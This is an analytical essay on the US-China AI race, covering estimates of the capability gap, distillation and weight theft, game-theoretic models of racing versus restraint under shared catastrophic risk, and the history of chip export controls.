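Most measurements put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In an April 2026 evaluation, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

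Whether seven months is a long time depends on how fast AI is improving. In 2025 METR had estimated that task lengths doubled about every seven months, compared with its later figure of 3.6. If a country follows the same trend with a fixed delay, the leader's models can do tasks longer than the follower's by these factors:

| Delay | If task length doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
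|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 15 times |

The figures are rough because Epoch AI measured the delay on a broader set of abilities than METR's tasks cover. Still, a follower that stays the same number of months behind can face a growing gap in what its models can do.

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argued that leads in AI disappear within months, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Caixin Global gave the AI Index's figure for 2026 as 2.7%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, which can't be true if it was measured on the same scale as Abiri's 2%.

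The AI Index bases its comparison on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference means little. At a rating of about 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which implies that people prefer the leading model's answer 56% of the time. The gap is small for everyday questions, but voters seldom test whether a model can break into a network.

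The gap was much wider on cyber tasks. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% on a test where leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rested on a single set of 41 tasks.

Moonshot then quickly closed part of that lead. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 2026) compares Moonshot's October model with one that Anthropic released in June. The two performed about equally well on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. The United States was still ahead because Anthropic had stronger models by then, but China had matched in only about four months a capability that an army might have needed years to turn into new weapons.

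Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model. Moonshot has published its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, so anyone with enough chips can download and run it. Open-weight models make it hard for any country to keep a capability to itself, and their developers can't recall them. According to a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

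That average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found in another analysis that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise would take about seven months. If open-weight models were only four months behind, the frontier must recently have been rising faster, at about 24 points a year. This is consistent with METR's evidence of acceleration.

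Followers can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means collecting its answers to many questions and training their own model to produce similar ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the method on its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems solved with the help of its larger model. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error solved 47%.

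Distillation works less well for abilities that don't appear in the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on cyber tasks. Plausibly, this is because American models often refuse to help with hacking, so they provide few examples to learn from. If so, distillation narrows the gap in ordinary uses faster than in dangerous ones, and a country could look almost level on general tests while still being well behind in cyber operations.

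A follower could catch up at once by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, when only the fifth would keep out a determined state. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. But a thief still needs engineers who can use and improve the model, or it will soon be out of date.

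A follower benefits from cheaper training even if it copies nothing. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes ten times the compute B can afford, B would have to wait about two years at the lowest estimate and less than seven months at the highest.

Some advantages are harder to copy. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead. A country with more chips can also run more copies of the same model. Smuggling can reduce this advantage, and Stewart (2026) cited trade data in *The Epoch Brief* suggesting that $3 billion of chips had been smuggled into China through Malaysia. But chips are bulky and expensive compared with a file of weights, and China would have to smuggle or make enough of them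 every year to keep up.

### Does a short lead make early use more tempting?

A lead that disappears quickly is usually worth less, because its holder has less time to use it. If B needs 18 months to build weapons with a new model and A catches up in seven, B may never have the advantage that A feared.

The danger is greater when B can use its lead immediately. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost of a confrontation is 20 and convertibility is 1. With a lead of 0.3, B expects 80 − 20 = 60 from coercion and 50 from peace. If its lead will fall to 0.15 by next year, it will then expect only 65 − 20 = 45 from coercion. B could wait to see whether talks succeeded if it expected its lead to last, but with a shrinking lead it can gain from coercion only by acting this year.

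The end of the American nuclear monopoly created a similar temptation. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, US Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned the proposal. Many considerations besides the odds of winning restrained it, and they might also restrain a government with a brief lead in AI. But a nuclear bombing could not be hidden, and a government might find it easier to approve a cyber operation that it hoped to deny.

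### Which uses of AI should worry a rival?

Offensive cyber tools and automated AI research give a rival the clearest reason to care about relative gains. A state can use a cyber lead before the lead disappears, and without losing much. Automated research can turn a few months' lead into a much larger gap in every other use of AI. AI that finds submarines or mobile missiles may take longer to develop, but it deserves similar concern because it could weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation.

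Autonomous weapons and factory automation threaten a rival more slowly. A country that sees its neighbour building drone factories has some time to respond, especially if it can get the same AI models. The threat would be greater if AI made factories expand so fast that a few months' delay left a country badly outnumbered. Ordinary economic uses, such as software for banks and shops, make a country richer without giving it much more power over others, unless they greatly increase its rate of growth.

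Rivals have little reason to compare gains in medical research and public health, since patients in both countries can benefit from the same discovery. A state should welcome some of its rival's uses of AI. If better AI helps China prevent an accidental missile launch or keep control of its own models, Americans are safer too, so the weight they give to that Chinese gain should be below zero.

A government can't always choose among these uses, because a single general-purpose model may be good at several of them. A rival that gets a better model for designing drugs may also get a better one for finding software flaws.

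## Does a bigger prize or a shared danger dominate in models of an AI race?

If very advanced AI might escape its developers' control, a government deciding whether to race has to weigh the prize against the risk of a disaster for everyone. In most formal models of this choice, the result depends on how much a state loses by coming second relative to how much it loses in a disaster. Concern for relative gains favors racing because it makes coming second worse and makes a disaster that also hits the rival seem less bad.

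### Enmity and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later authors have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

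A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then expect about s − Δ. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

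s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead Δ exceeds e. With a lead of 0.3, it takes full precautions if e is 0.3 or less. If e is 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of a disaster is 40%, and if e is 1, the chance is 70%.

Enmity combines the weight r with the loser's absolute loss. Suppose a safe AI gives the winner 100 and the loser 50, while a disaster leaves both with 0. Enmity is the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing, divided by the difference between the payoffs for winning and a disaster, after adjusting every payoff for r.

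| Weight r | Value of winning | Value of losing | Enmity e | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 30 | 0.67 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 1.00 | 70% |

Even two egoists run a 40% risk here, because the loser gets less than the winner. With r above 0.5, each side would prefer a disaster to the other's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but do not analyze it. In this two-team example it would not raise the risk further, because the follower would already have dropped every precaution and the leader could keep its safety at 0.3 without falling behind.

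A worse disaster has the same effect as lower enmity, because it makes second place look better by comparison. If the disaster costs each side 400, e falls to 0.1 for two egoists and the leader takes full precautions. The leader still takes full precautions at r = 0.5, where e is 0.27. But at r = 0.8, e is 0.64 and the chance of a disaster is 53%.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Consider the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enmity (e) at 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4. Having more competitors may weaken concern for relative gains (r), as Snidal found, but that reduces only the part of enmity that comes from r, since a team that comes second also loses in absolute terms.

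### Luck and information

The team with the best score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety effort, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1, but 95% of the time if m is 10. Cutting corners buys a better chance of winning in a decisive race, so states usually take more risk as m rises.

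The atomic bomb project may be an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a response to rising decisiveness. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which would have been reason enough for the spending and the secrecy.

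Information about rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, while one that learns it is close may drop its precautions to win. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the least risk when nobody knows anyone's capability. In the later model, whether open information is safer than secrecy depends on decisiveness. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, open information was safer until m reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. Inspectors who reveal how close two rivals are could therefore make a decisive race more dangerous, unless the rivals have also agreed to hold back.

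Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. That mistake explains the start of the build-up better than the rest of it, since the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

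The effect of a gap between rivals also depends on their hostility. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a related model by the same group implies that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. People behaved more like the hostile laggard in a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and were more likely to keep choosing it after both players had done so.

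### When a state can only race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sliding scale of safety with two policies. A state can pause, which means taking full precautions, or race, which means accepting a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C times the value of a safe win.

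Even if both states pause, one of them eventually and safely builds superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. Roussel and colleagues call this policy a moratorium, but in the model it is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban.

The gap Δ between the two states and the technological uncertainty σ determine who wins. If both choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability

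P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A low σ has the same effect as a high m in the previous model. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ.

Suppose Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time and the laggard wins 27%. The laggard can raise its chance to 62% by racing alone. If C is 2, racing is worth 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.34 to the laggard, compared with 0.27 for pausing, so it races. If C is 4, racing is worth 0.16, so the laggard pauses as long as it expects the frontrunner to do the same.

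At C = 4, the frontrunner narrowly prefers to race if it expects the laggard to race, because racing is worth 0.02 and pausing 0.00. Both states would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone. The frontrunner pauses regardless of what it expects the laggard to do only when C exceeds 4.3.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give these ranges of C for σ = 0.1:

| W | Lead Δ | Both race | Trust problem: both pause or both race | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
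|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 1.7 | 1.7 to 2.7 | never | above 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | below 0.6 | never | 0.6 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

With W at 0.7, the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, perhaps because its citizens can use the winner's medicines. In every row, both states become willing to pause at a lower C. Reasons to doubt that the first country to build very advanced AI could dominate the others are therefore also reasons to expect more restraint.

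Roussel and colleagues describe the race as dominant when the two states are nearly level. Their formulas only partly support this. Between equals, a race remains possible up to a C of 8.9, but a mutual pause can also hold once C reaches 1.6. With a lead of 0.1, a mutual pause requires a C of at least 2.8. A moderate lead can make a mutual pause harder because a laggard that expects to lose a careful race has less to lose by gambling.

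Raising the uncertainty σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes mutual restraint easier, because luck matters more and a state gains less from racing. With W at 1 and a lead of 0.1, both states then pause whenever C is above 1.4.

The 15% figure is a judgment that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI. The model uses the same number for the risk a state accepts and the speed it gains. At 5%, the laggard in the worked example would pause alongside the frontrunner only if C were above 4.8, while at 30% a C of 1.3 would be enough.

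C also depends on the prize, because it measures the disaster in units of a safe win. Suppose losing control would cost each state 10, however valuable a safe AI is. With a lead of 0.1 and W at 1, the two states respond to a growing prize like this:

- A prize of 1 makes C equal to 10, and both pause.
- A prize of 3 makes C about 3.3, and they have a trust problem.
- A prize of 5 makes C equal to 2, and both race.

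A more valuable technology therefore leaves less room for restraint unless the disaster it could cause also grows. In the most extreme scenarios that disaster is extinction, which can't get much worse, so perhaps only the prize can grow.

Concern for relative gains has a similar effect. Suppose the prize stays at 1 and C at 10, but each state subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own. Winning is then worth 1, losing −r, and losing control −10(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the two states behave like egoists facing a C of 3, so they have a trust problem. At r = 0.8 they behave like egoists facing a C of about 0.7, so they race, even though the actual C is still 10.

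### How relative gains discount a shared loss

The general rule is short. If both sides lose L, a state that counts its rival's payoff with weight r has a utility of

−L + rL = −(1 − r)L.

An egoist counts the whole loss, but a state with r = 0.8 counts only a fifth of it, because its rival's loss offsets the rest.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lone cheater got 200, two cooperators got 100 each, two defectors got 0, and a lone cooperator got −100. Suppose cooperating means holding back AI development, defecting means racing, and a race between the two now costs each side 80 because of the danger it creates. The critical discount factor becomes

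(100 + 200r)/(280 + 20r).

The last column of the table covers a different case, in which both sides suffer the loss of 80 if either of them races.

| Weight r | No shared loss | Loss of 80 if both race | Loss of 80 if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shared danger makes a promise of restraint much easier to enforce between egoists. The danger helps less as r rises, and at r = 1 it doesn't help at all.

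A larger danger can also change what a state does when its rival is already racing. Suppose each side loses 400 if both race. With its rival racing, a state gets −100 − 200r if it holds back and −400(1 − r) if it joins the race. It therefore holds back if r is below 0.5 and races if r is above 0.5.

A state that holds back while its rival races is surrendering, which is different from mutual restraint. With r below 0.5, the game resembles chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. A government that conspicuously starts building first may hope to frighten its rival into stopping. Threatening to race forever if the other side cheats also becomes less credible, because the victim would rather give way than carry out the threat. So a bigger danger can keep two states from both racing at the same time without bringing them to an agreement.

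In practice, rivals seldom suffer equal losses. With r at 0.8, if a state loses 100 in a disaster and its rival loses 150, the state's payoff is −100 + 0.8 × 150 = 20. It would welcome the disaster, just as a country at war may accept damage to its own economy from a blockade that hurts the enemy more.

### Does it take two racers to cause a disaster?

The result for a loss of 400 assumes that disaster happens only if both states race. That could be right if the danger comes from haste, because a state with no competitor can take its time. But a single careless developer could also lose control of its AI.

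If one racer creates the whole danger, a state whose rival is racing faces the loss of 400 whatever it does, so the loss doesn't affect its decision and it always does better by racing too. If its rival is holding back, racing alone brings 200 + 100r − 400(1 − r) and restraint brings 100 − 100r, so restraint is better if r is below 0.5. The threshold for r is the same, but the danger now deters the first racer instead of the second, so two states below the threshold can both hold back if they trust each other.

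If a second racer adds only part of the danger, only that part gives it a reason to stay out. Suppose each side would lose 4,000 if control were lost, and the chance of that is 10% with one racer and 15% with two. The second racer adds an expected loss of 200 for each side, so a state facing a racing rival holds back only if r is below 0.25.

In the post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher considers a race in which building superintelligence is dangerous even for a side that builds it alone. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. If winning is worth 1 and a disaster −9, building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If a disaster is worth −99, the threshold falls to 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, in which both sides prefer restraint if they can rely on each other.

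The post's claim that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race holds only for egoists. With r above zero, a government counts its rival's defeat as a benefit of winning. If losing is worth −1, the 10% threshold rises to 25% at r = 0.5 and to 50% at r = 0.8. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger and still face a prisoner's dilemma because they care about relative gains.

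Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also think the United States and China are closer to a stag hunt. They reason that one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop the other from using it. This argument is weaker, because a model that both countries can copy may still help one coerce the other.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a much gloomier conclusion from the cancelling loss. Each of two states can pay I to deploy an AI worth V. The AI works safely with probability π, and otherwise both states lose D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, then

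- the state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and
- the other state expects −(1 − π)D.

Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, regardless of D. With I at 10, π at 0.5, V at 50 and D at 100, the first state expects to lose 35 and the second to lose 50. So each tries to be first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region", which widens as D grows. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that doesn't launch can usually expect to survive.

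A larger danger can even speed up the race if each state thinks its rival is less careful. In Tan's example of a would-be saviour, a state deploys first to stop such a rival from doing so. Suppose I is 10, and a state thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Once D is above 100, the state would rather deploy first even if its AI were worth nothing to it. Both governments could reason this way, though at most one can be right that its AI is safer.

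These results depend on the rival being about to deploy. Tan contrasts them with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the first mover's advantage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly found that adding cumulative risks to a race game could create conditions for cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to do so.

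### How fast to go

Governments and companies also choose how fast to develop AI, and can change speed later. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much of the rush among three AI companies is due to the prize. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

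Each company hurries partly to beat the others and partly because it ignores the danger its speed creates for them. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. The contest's share of the gap is 65% when averaged over both orders of removal, and 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead.

These percentages rest on an assumption, not on measurements of how companies behave. Gan assumed that racing companies devote half of their computing power to research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. Gan found that the danger companies impose on each other cannot by itself explain a race that fast. The model also has no term for hostility, and two governments that minded each other's success would have a further reason to hurry.

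In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Going faster than safety research allows exposes both to a disaster that would end all their profits. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing at every stage is not. In between, either pattern is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

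In this model, rivalry can make restraint easier. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, so β/α plays a role similar to r. If safety research advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed of development, restraint is possible once the risk reaches (1 − g)(α − β), while a race remains possible up to (1 − g)α. With α at 2 and g at 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the risk at which restraint becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.25.

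The reason is that two companies that harm each other gain little by speeding up together, but each would still lose everything in a disaster, and the other's ruin would not make up for it. Fudenberg and Koh also found restraint harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models for a while. Their model is about companies, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

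### No government is indifferent to its own destruction

The formula −(1 − r)L implies that a state with r at 1 wouldn't mind being wiped out along with its rival. No government behaves like that. Lieshout showed the same weakness in Grieco's formula with an example of a state that, according to the formula, should refuse an alliance and perish.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further in the same direction. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its opponent's capability, which is the r formula. It concludes that competition locks the world into a high-risk outcome. But this measure has no term for a disaster, so no danger could make a country in the model slow down.

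By Powell's reasoning, the discount makes sense for a loss that both states survive, such as an AI accident that shuts down banks in both countries, but not for extinction, because there would be no rival left to fear.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume in *The Manhattan Trap* that states put survival first. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also greatly raise the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. On these assumptions, two rival countries face a trust problem, and cooperation is the better strategy.

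One measure of how much this matters is the chance of disaster needed to make a state hold back while its rival races. Suppose each side loses 10,000 in a disaster, a hundred times the benefit of mutual restraint, and a disaster happens only if both race.

| Weight r | Chance needed if r discounts the state's own destruction | Chance needed if its own destruction counts in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
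| 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 2.8% |
| 1 | no chance is high enough | 3% |

If survival counts in full, even the most competitive government accepts a risk of at most 3%. Concern for relative gains still makes a state accept more risk than an egoist would, but no more than three times as much.

A ruling party that expected to lose power if it lost the race might see defeat as almost as bad as a disaster, and enmity would be close to 1 again. Citizens who would survive the change of government might not see defeat as that bad.

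Governments have also accepted small risks of human extinction. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the United States went ahead with the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The government cared about survival but thought the chance of disaster was low enough to ignore. In the table, a government that puts the chance of an AI disaster at 0.5% races at every value of r, while one that puts it at 5% holds back at every value of r if it counts its own survival in full.

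## Have the United States and China treated AI as a contest for relative advantage?

American and Chinese officials have talked about winning in AI for years. Talk is weak evidence, because a government that expects to bargain has a reason to exaggerate how much it minds its rival's gains. Behaviour is better evidence, particularly if a government has

- refused a profitable exchange because its rival would profit more,
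- paid to slow its rival down, or
- agreed only to measures that leave its relative position untouched.

Accepting a loss to slow a rival down is the most revealing behavior, because it puts a lower limit on r. If A loses 10 from a restriction and B loses 40, A's utility from it is −10 + 40r, so A imposes it only if r is above 0.25. This r includes both A's fear of what B might do with its gains and any dislike of B's success, because either motive could lead A to impose the same restriction.

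Agreements that don't change relative position are much weaker evidence of whether the two governments care about relative gains. Rivals who care intensely about them will sign a deal that benefits both sides equally, but so will rivals who care only about their own gains. Such deals are informative only if the two governments have also rejected others that would have helped both and changed the gap between them.

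### The 2022 chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American export controls. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Sullivan said it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can tolerate its rival's progress as long as it matches that progress. If it wants the largest possible lead, it loses something every time its rival improves. Taken literally, that goal implies an r of 1, though Sullivan presumably didn't mean to pursue the lead regardless of the consequences.

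Three weeks later, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. American companies bore much of the cost. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had already told investors that an earlier government order could cost it about $400 million in sales in one quarter. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, expected to lose at least $2 billion in revenue in 2023.

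Concern for company revenue can't explain the export controls, because they cost companies so much. Protectionism doesn't fit either, because Chinese firms were buying Nvidia's best chips and had nothing comparable to sell in America. The Biden administration also didn't treat the controls as something to trade for Chinese concessions. Domestic politics may have helped, since both parties wanted to look tough on China a month before the midterm elections.

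The administration gave a military explanation, saying that China could use the chips to develop nuclear weapons and speed up military planning. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that the United States would not compromise on such concerns even when they forced trade-offs with its economic interests. She also denied that it wanted to hold back China's economic modernisation. This explanation is close to Powell's account, in which a state gives up profit because of what its rival could do with the goods.

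Beijing didn't believe the denial. Its Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead supports Xi's reading on chips. That reading fits American policy as a whole less well, since trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022. But chip policy is hard to separate from policy toward the wider economy when the technology is general-purpose. If AI raises productivity in every industry, controls meant to hold back Chinese weapons also hold back Chinese hospitals and carmakers, whatever Yellen intended.

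### The race plan and the H200

The Trump administration used the language of rivalry more freely. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which opened by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration reasoned that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and get broad economic and military benefits.

Much of the plan would have made sense even without competition from China. It proposed faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more training for workers, which a government might want simply for growth. Companies that wanted these measures anyway could also use the race to argue for them. Only some of the proposals, such as stricter enforcement of chip controls, are hard to justify without a rival.

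Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

American policy on chip sales meanwhile went back and forth. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration let sales resume. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

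This decision is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Washington simply maximises its lead, because the H200 is better than both of the Nvidia chips that the United States barred from China in 2022.

The fee did little to protect America's relative position. If Nvidia pays it out of its own revenue, the US Treasury has a financial reason to favor the sale, but China gains as much as before, so the sale is no safer. The split changes only if Chinese buyers pay more. Suppose a sale brings the United States 10 and China 30, as in the opening deal, and r is 0.5. The American government's utility is 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5. If the price then rises by 5, the United States gains 15 and China 25, and the utility rises to 15 − 0.5 × 25 = 2.5.

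Revenue was therefore probably one motive. Trade bargaining was probably another, because Trump announced the decision less than six weeks after he and Xi agreed to a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

But supporters of chip sales also made a relative-gains argument. They said that a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia sends less money to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and keeps depending on American software. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. On this view, a ban helps China in the long run. Two officials with the same r could support opposite policies because they disagree about which policy makes China stronger.

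The terms also preserved an American lead. Trump kept Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, out of the deal. The rules that followed in January 2026 capped H200 sales to Chinese customers at half the quantity sold to American customers, so the limit for China would rise only if Americans bought more. The United States had in effect gone back to staying a generation or two ahead, the policy that Sullivan had rejected.

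Chinese companies then bought few of the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Bessent had an interest in making the sales look harmless, but his claim fits earlier Chinese behaviour. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

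China thus seems to have passed up a profitable exchange. It may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales, as European governments once protected their telephone manufacturers. It also had good reason to fear dependence, since Washington had already cut off the H20 once. A country that relies on its rival's chips can lose them in a crisis, and fear of that loss is a concern about relative power even if Chinese officials don't mind Nvidia making a profit.

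### Is China racing too?

Chinese officials generally reject the idea of an AI race. When a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: China and the US are in communication about the leaders' meeting*). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said China sees America's "zero sum" mindset, its wish to widen the gap, as the main problem (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

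This criticism has some basis in American policy, since Sullivan and Trump both described the aim as a lead over others. But Beijing's words do not show that its own r is low. Sharing a technology helps the country that is behind catch up, so a follower that cared only about relative position would also call for AI to be shared.

Some of China's planning documents are also competitive. Its 2017 national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came five years before the American chip controls, so China's ambition can't be only a reaction to them. But wanting to be first in innovation doesn't necessarily mean wanting others to fail.

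China has also restricted exports at some cost to its own sellers. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, with special scrutiny of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

China suspended both measures in November 2025 as part of the truce with Washington, which suggests that it mainly wanted leverage, although it had first appeared to be slowing its rival at its own expense. A government that restricts exports to keep a rival weak should be reluctant to bargain the restriction away, because the rival would then recover. A government that wants a concession should be willing to lift the restriction in return for one. By the same test, the American ban on the H20 looks more like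 leverage than the 2022 controls do, and the ban on Blackwell looks less like it.

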